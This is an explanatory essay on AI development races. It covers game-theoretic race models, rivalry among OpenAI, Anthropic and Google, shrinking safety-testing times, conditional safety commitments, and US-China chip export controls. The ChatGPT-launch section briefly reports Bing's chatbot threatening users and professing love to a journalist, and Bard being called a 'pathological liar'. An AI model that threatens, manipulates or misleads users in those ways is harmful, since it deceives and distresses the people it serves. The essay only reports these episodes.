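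The 2013 model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it cannot describe a bloc facing an outside rival. Suppose instead that two allies have an enmity of 0.2 towards each other, and that the enmity between each ally and an outsider is 1 in both directions. If nobody knows any capability and all three start out equally safe, an ally that cuts corners is as likely to overtake its friend as its enemy. Its gain depends on its average enmity, 0.6, while the outsider's depends on an enmity of 1, so the outsider has more reason to cut corners. The allies must then decide how to respond. A second allied programme also makes it more likely that someone in the bloc will win, which the allies may value enough to accept some extra risk. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmity could vary between teams, but they do not work out the consequences.

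Enmity also depends on the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because losing the race would do a lot of harm. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut safety to be first with a slightly better fighter jet. Friendly countries could therefore have high enmity in a race for AI if they believed that the winner would dominate the others.

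### When openness makes a race safer

Luck plays no part once the teams in the 2013 model have chosen their safety levels, since the highest score always wins. Research is not like that, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. If one of two states leads by g points, its chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−mg))

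where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model turns into the 2013 one. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent if m = 2, but to 88 per cent if m = 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners achieves more.

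Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but drastically cut safety to get ahead if they find they are nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that full information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes more dangerous once m passes about 6. The result also depends on enmity. In the 2013 model, where the race is as decisive as possible, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are still safer when everything is public, with a 42 per cent risk of disaster compared with 56 per cent.

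This is because the danger in an open race comes mostly from states that are almost level and are fighting over a tiny lead. When luck plays a larger part in the outcome, a tiny lead is worth much less, so both states quickly become more careful. In a secret race, the danger comes mostly from weak states that suspect they are behind, and luck has less effect on how careful they are. In this model, a race in which states know nothing about anyone's abilities is still at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own, but states in a real race will usually have some idea of their own abilities.

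Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is best early in a race, when nobody is sure what will work, and that secrecy may be safer near the end or in a well-understood field. They think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials were much more confident of success and the work was secret. But the Second World War had also spread by then, which would have given governments a reason for secrecy whatever the physicists had learned.

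They also use the missile gap as an example of the danger of secrecy, since the Americans rushed because they believed they were behind. The example is an imperfect fit, because states in the model don't know a rival's capability but do know the true range of possible capabilities and their odds, while the Americans had misjudged the odds. Openness would have helped in 1960 only if the Americans could have checked what the Soviets told them.

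The advice to be open early and secretive late would also be hard to follow. Governments would have to agree on when a race had become decisive, and by then each would already know a good deal about the others. A state that did not consider the race decisive might still cut corners because it thought its rival did. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying this in later work.

### The dangerous laggard

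In the open version of the 2013 race, the second-best team threatens to build a dangerous AI but never does, because the leader cuts safety just enough to make carrying out the threat not worthwhile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, and in its model the laggard may deploy the unsafe technology.

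They find that if the laggard is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, it holds back and will use a risky technology only if it catches up. If the states are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it is willing to gamble while it is still behind. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to take such a big gamble.

A calculation with the payoffs from the 2013 model shows why. Suppose the leader is certain to build a safe system if the laggard waits, which gives the laggard a payoff of 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If the laggard instead rushes out a system that works with probability p and otherwise causes a disaster, it does better than by waiting when p is greater than 1 − e. If p is 0.3, a laggard with an enmity of 0.9 will rush, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1, even though this means a 70 per cent chance of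 disaster for everyone. At the same p, a laggard with an enmity of 0.5 will wait. A very weak laggard whose rushed system has a 5 per cent chance of working will also wait, even if its enmity is 0.9.

A larger lead can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the work by Stafford and colleagues as finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Trying to hold back a hostile rival may make it more reckless, unless the leader can push it so far behind that taking risks would be hopeless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also found, in the laboratory, that players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

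### When safety research backfires

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, as a driver might go faster after fitting better brakes. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect, called risk compensation, can weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer if competitors are not already using them.

The same calculation shows how safety research could raise total risk. A laggard with an enmity of 0.3 gets 0.7 by waiting. If its rushed system would work with probability 0.6, it waits and there is no disaster. If safety research raises that probability to 0.8, the laggard rushes, and the risk of disaster goes from zero to 20 per cent, even though a rushed system is now half as likely to fail.

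This is probably an unusual case. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that studies competition in AI, describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. In that model too, companies may respond to a safety breakthrough by building more powerful and riskier systems until the whole benefit is gone. But total risk ends up higher than before only if the breakthrough works equally well for systems at every level of performance and one particular formula decides the winner. The group considers this highly unlikely in practice.

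In the model, safety research is sure to reduce the risk when developers are already pushing performance as far as they can, because they cannot trade the added safety for more speed. Oddly, this means a small safety advance may do the most good among the least careful companies. Among moderately careful ones, only a large advance is guaranteed to reduce the risk. The model leaves out the possibility that safety research also helps developers push performance further, which would bring some of the risk back.

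### A race in many rounds

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) ask when a regulator should step in. Their race takes W rounds of development. Taking safety precautions lowers a developer's payoff by c in each round and keeps its speed at 1. A developer that ignores safety avoids this loss and moves at a higher speed, v. The developers share a small benefit b in each round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish gets a much larger prize, B, which is split if there is a tie. A developer that always ignores safety has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. A regulator may also catch it in any round, and it then gets nothing for that round.

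The simulated developers tend to copy those who are doing better, with occasional mistakes and experiments, instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some are always careful, some always rush, and some start out careful and then copy their opponent's previous move. This approach, called evolutionary game theory, suits companies that imitate successful competitors more than they work out their best strategy.

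When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two careful developers finish together and earn an average of B/(2W) a round. Two that rush finish sooner but may suffer a setback, so they earn (1 − p)vB/(2W). Developers as a group do better by being careful when

p > 1 − 1/v

But a developer that rushes against a careful one takes the whole prize, worth (1 − p)vB/W a round, and leaves the other with almost nothing. Careful behaviour is likely to spread through the population only if it earns more on average against an equal mix of careful and rushing opponents. That requires

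p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If rushing makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, the danger is great enough that developers learn to be careful without being told. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off being careful, but rushing spreads anyway, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. Han and colleagues recommend regulation in this range. Below 0.33, developers rush and are better off for it, so rules that slow them down do harm. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because in a larger group someone is more likely to rush and take the prize.

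The claim that regulation can do harm needs a large qualification, because Han and colleagues count only what the developers earn. If p is 0.2 and rushing is 50 per cent faster, rushing earns developers 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2 times as much as being careful. This calculation leaves out harm to bystanders, even if they are hurt in one race out of five. Han and colleagues also try a version in which a setback harms the other developer, and find that the thresholds for a short race stay the same. But they still leave out bystanders, as well as customers who would gain from getting the technology sooner. A real regulator would have to weigh the effects on both groups, which could move the thresholds a long way in either direction.

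In a very long race, the benefits in each round matter more than the final prize, and Han and colleagues find that developers can be too careful. Suppose the benefit per round is b = 4, the cost of safety is c = 1, and nobody monitors the developers. The group earns more by rushing as long as p, the probability that rushing ends in disaster, is below 0.5. But once p is above 0.25, developers who copy their opponents' behaviour have the advantage over those who always rush. Han and colleagues would therefore encourage more risk when p is between 0.25 and 0.5.

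This result depends on an odd feature of the payoffs, which is that a developer that copies a rushing opponent faces no risk of a setback of its own, even though it also rushes from the second round onwards. In the version where a setback harms both developers fully, the gap between 0.25 and 0.5 disappears. The advice for long races is therefore much less secure than that for short ones.

How often developers rush also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same race on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Rushing became much less common in both short and long races, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by concentrating on a small number of participants. Almost nothing changed on a regular grid,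 where every developer had the same number of neighbours. The original version, in which any developer may face any other, may better describe the few companies that build frontier models, because they mostly compete directly with one another.

### Where the assumptions may fail

The 2013 model has one winner, but several AI companies can sell good models at the same time. Sharing the prize lowers the stakes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every team to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away a share t, and the teams consider those donations a fraction d as bad as a disaster, they behave as if enmity had been multiplied by

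(1 − t)/(1 − td)

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, µ = 1 and enmity is 1. If they promise to give two-thirds of the prize to causes for which d is 0.5, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 and the probability of disaster drops from 67 to 42 per cent. Although the winner gives away most of the prize, each team's average payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.29 because disaster is less likely. Making the promise believable is difficult. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a powerful AI might be able to disrupt any legal attempt to collect the money.

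Having several active developers also adds risk. In the 2013 model only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but in practice the runner-up tests and releases systems too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the safety of both states contribute to the result. In one case, two states know nothing about their capabilities, µ and enmity are both 1, and luck plays no part in the race. If both states contribute equally, each chooses a safety level of 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the probability of disaster rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This is because each state gives up as much speed for being careful as before but gets only half as much safety in return.

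Another doubtful assumption is that a given increase in safety always slows a team by the same amount. In the 2013 model, raising safety by 0.1 lowers a team's score by 0.1, however capable the team is. A developer that makes its model follow instructions more reliably may improve both its safety and its usefulness, at least for a while. For more powerful systems, safety may require giving up more speed. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, and its results depend heavily on how quickly the cost of safety rises with performance.

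Waiting can also make safety easier to achieve, if researchers use the time to learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance while a safety threshold rises steadily by itself. (Fudenberg also studied patent races in 1983.) The firms are in danger only when the more capable one passes the threshold, and the danger grows as it moves further beyond. They can race ahead or pace themselves so that safety keeps up. If the risk of disaster is low, they race forever, and if it is high, only pacing can last. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, as in an assurance game.

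Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a time before release. This is nearly the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing more about rivals was often dangerous. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once. In a longer race, a firm that sees its rival speeding up can respond, and the rival knows it. This matters for AI companies, which release new models every few months and can keep adjusting to one another.

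In some models, a larger potential disaster does not make the players more careful. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player equally, and that harm cancels out when they decide whether to wait or deploy. They race however bad the catastrophe might be. This result holds only if waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely.

All these models also assume that the players know more about the payoffs than real developers do. Teams in the 2013 model know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. Able researchers looking at the same evidence disagree enormously about the danger of AI, and the most optimistic developer may be the one that goes ahead. If five developers each have an independent 20 per cent chance of badly underestimating the risk, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will. Good evidence of a danger they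 had missed would give rivals a reason to slow down, although learning how close they are to winning might make them reckless.

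## Competition between AI companies, 2010 to 2026

The number of competing AI companies has grown because people who distrusted the existing developers kept starting new ones, whereas most race models fix the number of competitors at the start. In the 2013 model, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, and this kind of distrust increases both.

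### How rivals produced more rivals

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI, a goal that few researchers then took seriously. Google bought the company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale gave DeepMind money and computers, but its founders did not entirely trust their new owner. They asked for an ethics board as part of the deal. They later sought a more independent legal status, which Google refused, according to a May 2021 report in the Wall Street Journal.

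The sale also worried people outside Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection drawn largely from a later court case. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others.

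OpenAI competed with DeepMind from its founding. Just before OpenAI was announced, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to his recruits, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. He also told colleagues that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Compton had reasoned in roughly the same way about German physicists in 1942.

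OpenAI's founders said they would share their research widely so that no single company controlled AI. In private they expected to become less open over time. Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruiting. Emery-Xu and colleagues later derived much the same advice from their model, but their concern was everyone's safety rather than recruiting.

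A decade later, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk was suing OpenAI when he testified, so the old emails are better evidence of what he thought in 2015, and they do show that fear of Google came first.

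The founders soon also distrusted one another. In 2017 they concluded that advanced AI would cost billions of dollars, more than they could raise as a nonprofit. In messages that OpenAI (2024) published, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator instead. Musk left in February 2018, after warning that OpenAI was certain to fail relative to Google. OpenAI selected these messages while it was fighting Musk in court, but his own emails confirm that he wanted initial control of the company.

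Musk started xAI in March 2023. The next month he told Fox News that he was starting late but would try to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose, while Altman accused him of trying to weaken a competitor. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The verdict therefore did not settle which of them was right.

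Anthropic came out of a separate split at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. According to Fortune, they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. The Decoder reports that Amodei told an interviewer he left because he had lost trust in the leaders' sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. Personal grievances also played a part. A timeline in The Decoder, based on reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, includes clashes with Brockman and disputes over control. Amodei also felt that he was missing out on recognition and important meetings.

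All these founders said they wanted AI to be safe and benefit everyone. They disagreed mostly about who could be trusted to control it, so it is hard to separate their disputes over values from a contest for power.

### ChatGPT and the rush to respond

Time magazine later reported that Anthropic had trained a chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but had not released it, partly because it feared setting off a race. Google was also keeping its conversational model, LaMDA, from the general public. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that December that because of its size, the company risked more damage to its reputation than a start-up did if its chatbot made things up.

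OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that its leaders had worried that a rival might release a chatbot first, and that employees got ChatGPT ready in about two weeks. Other companies did have similar systems, but at least two had chosen to wait before releasing them. The Manhattan Project had similarly hurried to beat a German programme that was proceeding without urgency.

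Three weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of whether new AI products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Ten days after presenting the new Bing, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions.

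In April 2023, Bloomberg reported that Google employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that found the chatbot was not ready. In the same month, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Hassabis, who runs the combined Google DeepMind, has since warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*.

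These launches mostly embarrassed the companies and did little lasting harm. Still, Google's reasons for waiting were about as good in February 2023 as they had been in November. The main change was that it now had more to lose by waiting. ChatGPT's popularity had also given Google evidence that the public would forgive more mistakes than the company had assumed.

### Less time for testing

Press reports on OpenAI give the clearest figures for how long a company tested its models before release. The Washington Post reported one of these figures in July 2024, and the Financial Times reported two more in April 2025.

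| Model | Release | Reported time for safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of the most dangerous capabilities |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers |

People involved in the work blamed competition. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had planned GPT-4o's launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

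OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. The Decoder describes a framework from the same month as the Financial Times report, in which OpenAI relies on automated tests and supplements them with in-depth reviews. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know to look for. Comparing GPT-4 with later models is a little unfair, because GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, while later releases came more often and built on systems that OpenAI had already examined. The figures come from a small number of insiders, most unnamed, and cover only one company.

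### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". That April OpenAI published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for precautions.

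Seven years later OpenAI added a very different clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles the most severe risks. OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the danger has really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

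Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this meant pausing if the company could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy and warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and made two promises to delay that depend on its competitors.

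| Promise | When it applies | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly relax its own requirements, within limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
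| Anthropic, February 2026 | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |

OpenAI's charter applies when OpenAI is behind and Anthropic's first promise applies when Anthropic is ahead, so neither requires a company to slow down when the two are level. In several of the models, a close race is the most dangerous kind. Anthropic's first promise resembles the leader's behaviour in the open version of the 2013 model, where the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. Its second promise suits an assurance game, but it requires strong evidence about every competitor, so a single secretive or careless company would release Anthropic from it.

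Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but that it wanted to prepare for it. Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, responded in Axios that all the AI laboratories give in to the incentives. He also blamed the companies for the race because they had resisted turning their voluntary promises into laws binding on everyone. Fortune (2025) reported similar criticism of OpenAI's 2025 clause.

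Anthropic's argument is strongest if a rival would take its place, because pausing would then change who builds a dangerous system but not whether anyone does. The argument is weaker if each additional system brings its own chance of an accident, as in the version of the race that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, in which the safety of both states matters. In that case, a company that relaxes its rules to keep up adds to the danger its rival already poses. OpenAI's condition about overall risk has a related weakness. Five companies could each honestly conclude that their own adjustment made little difference, even though the five adjustments together made a large one.

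Anthropic has amended its policy several times since February, but the wording about a significant lead remains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July. An April amendment clarified that the company may also pause when these clauses do not require it. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, it announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so its 2025 clause may change.

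In November Anthropic's first promise came closer to taking effect. The policy counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. The second test requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible main cause. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that on 2 November the company told investors it might "imminently meet" this definition. Eight days later Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

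The promise still requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The research firm PitchBook (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to twelve months. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, without a numerical threshold, and acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure. The promise could therefore apply in principle but never lead to a delay.

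### The cost of staying in the race

In July 2017 Sutskever thought AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. At its third-quarter rate, the company would need roughly thirteen years to bring in that much revenue, so the commitments make sense only if it keeps growing quickly.

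Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but quarterly growth slowed from about 144 to 47 per cent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. Price cuts and discounts, possibly in response to competitors' price cuts, also reduced its revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million.

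Despite these losses, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic could afford a delay of some months that a struggling start-up could not. The pressure on it comes more from needing future sales to justify its contracts.

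*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz concludes that the company is unwilling to slow frontier AI development on its own. He also reads it as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI research. Anthropic's safety policy treats that ability as one of the most serious dangers because it could make every other threat develop very fast. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

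Its rivals are spending on a similar scale. In November 2025, OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue of more than $20 billion, and Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. CNBC reported the following February that OpenAI had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The companies also compete over when to sell shares. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts think going first could be decisive, because investors may not have the appetite for two large AI offerings at once.

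Two features of Anthropic's finances may soften the rivalry. Special shares will let the founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, so outside shareholders would find it hard to force them to speed up. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $121.3 billion on computing from Google, which owns part of the company. This should lower what the race models call Google's enmity, because Google earns money when Anthropic does well. It also makes Anthropic dependent on a competitor for computing it needs.

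### Can competition spread good practice?

Anthropic's founders argued that powerful AI was coming whether or not careful developers took part, so careful developers should be at the frontier. They also expected that competing on safety would push rivals to raise their own safety standards. Dubach says in *Two Anthropics* that the rest of the argument depends on this second claim, known as the "race to the top". If rivals don't raise their standards in response, Anthropic has mainly added another fast competitor.

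The best evidence for the claim is the spread of published safety frameworks. Anthropic released its policy in September 2023 and later wrote that it had hoped other companies would draw on it. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. The frameworks share a basic design, in which the company tests its models for particular dangerous abilities and strengthens its safeguards when it finds them.

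Competition was only one reason for this. A nonprofit now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. Anthropic's example probably made it easier for governments to ask for them, because they could point to a company that had already published one.

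Companies did not always follow the practices they had adopted. Google released a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report. xAI released Grok 4 that July without one, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it for this. Some companies also made their safeguards conditional on what rivals did. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them, and OpenAI added its own clause two months later. The timing does not prove that the companies copied each other, since all three faced the same pressures, but companies that watch each other closely can learn to loosen their rules as well as tighten them.

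Amodei has argued that customers reward caution because "businesses value trust and reliability". Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, which is consistent with this, but there are other explanations. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, and PitchBook points to its programming tool, Claude Code, which had 54 per cent of the business market for AI coding. Anthropic's best model at the time also scored 69.2 per cent on a test of programming skill, compared with 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's.

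A business that buys a dependable coding assistant is paying for one kind of safety, since it wants a tool that follows instructions. It has much less reason to pay for precautions that stop a stranger from using the same model to make a biological weapon, because most of the benefit goes to people who are not customers.

Consumers have sometimes rewarded a company for taking a public stand. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the dispute and got the business that Anthropic had given up. Customers were also reacting to how the military would use AI, so the episode is weak evidence about whether they would wait longer for a better-tested model. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022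 is more relevant to that question, and it let OpenAI make ChatGPT the best-known chatbot in the world.

Some critics think talk of safety mainly protects the companies already ahead. In a dispute reported by Fortune (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia accused Amodei of lobbying for rules that would hold back open-weight developers, and said this was no "race to the top". Nvidia had its own interest, because more developers mean more buyers for its chips. Anthropic replied that it supported strong export controls and wanted to protect America's lead, which is as much an argument about beating foreign rivals as about safety.

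SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* reports that the industry expects Anthropic's share sale to show whether safety measures raise or lower a company's value. The share price will be a rough measure of this at best, because it will also reflect computing costs, demand for coding tools and how well OpenAI's next model performs.

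## Competition between the United States and China, 2017 to 2026

American AI companies compete mainly with one another, but the US government worries most about China. Since 2017, most of the large steps either government has taken in AI were responses to something the other did or seemed about to do.

### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that people in China have played for more than two thousand years. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told the New York Times that the match was a sort of Sputnik moment for the government. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, which described AI as a new focus of international competition. The plan set goals for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major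 breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Much of it concerned uses in factories, hospitals and cities, but it also covered defence and committed the government to introducing laws and safety rules.

The 2030 target drew most of the attention in Washington. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the commissioners reported that the United States was unprepared and that China could overtake it within a decade. They wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. Both sides now had an argument for spending more, because Chinese planners had thought they were far behind and the Americans thought a determined rival was about to pass them.

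In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said the United States now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, instead of aiming to stay a fixed distance ahead. The first big set of export controls came three weeks later. A government that wants the largest possible lead has a reason to keep tightening its controls whatever the other side does.

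### How the controls work

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Because all three depend on American technology, the United States claims authority over many of their products wherever they are made. An exporter may therefore need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even for a sale between two foreign countries.

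The October 2022 rules covered chips and the equipment for making them. BIS has said the rules are meant to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". Officials rate a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. At first they restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia slowed the links on its best chips and kept selling them to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

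| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 because of its slower links |
| H20 | About 2,400 | Needed a licence from April 2025; the government agreed to grant licences that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The score does not account for memory speed. The H20's memory is faster than that of the far more powerful H100, which makes the H20 useful for running a finished model. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

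Biden's officials described the controls as narrow and aimed at military uses. Xi Jinping, China's leader, complained in March 2023 of Western "containment, encirclement and suppression". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the long-term effort as denying Chinese companies the computing power for frontier models "for military and civilian purposes", which is closer to Xi's view. The same chips can train a targeting system or a shopping assistant, so the controls restrict both.

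### A Manhattan Project for AGI, and DeepSeek

In November 2024 another congressional body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI in its first recommendation. It wanted the government to give leading AI companies long-term contracts and to give AI high priority for defence supplies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission offered little evidence that Beijing had a programme of this kind. The Manhattan Project was also a poor model, because it had raced against a German effort that was barely under way.

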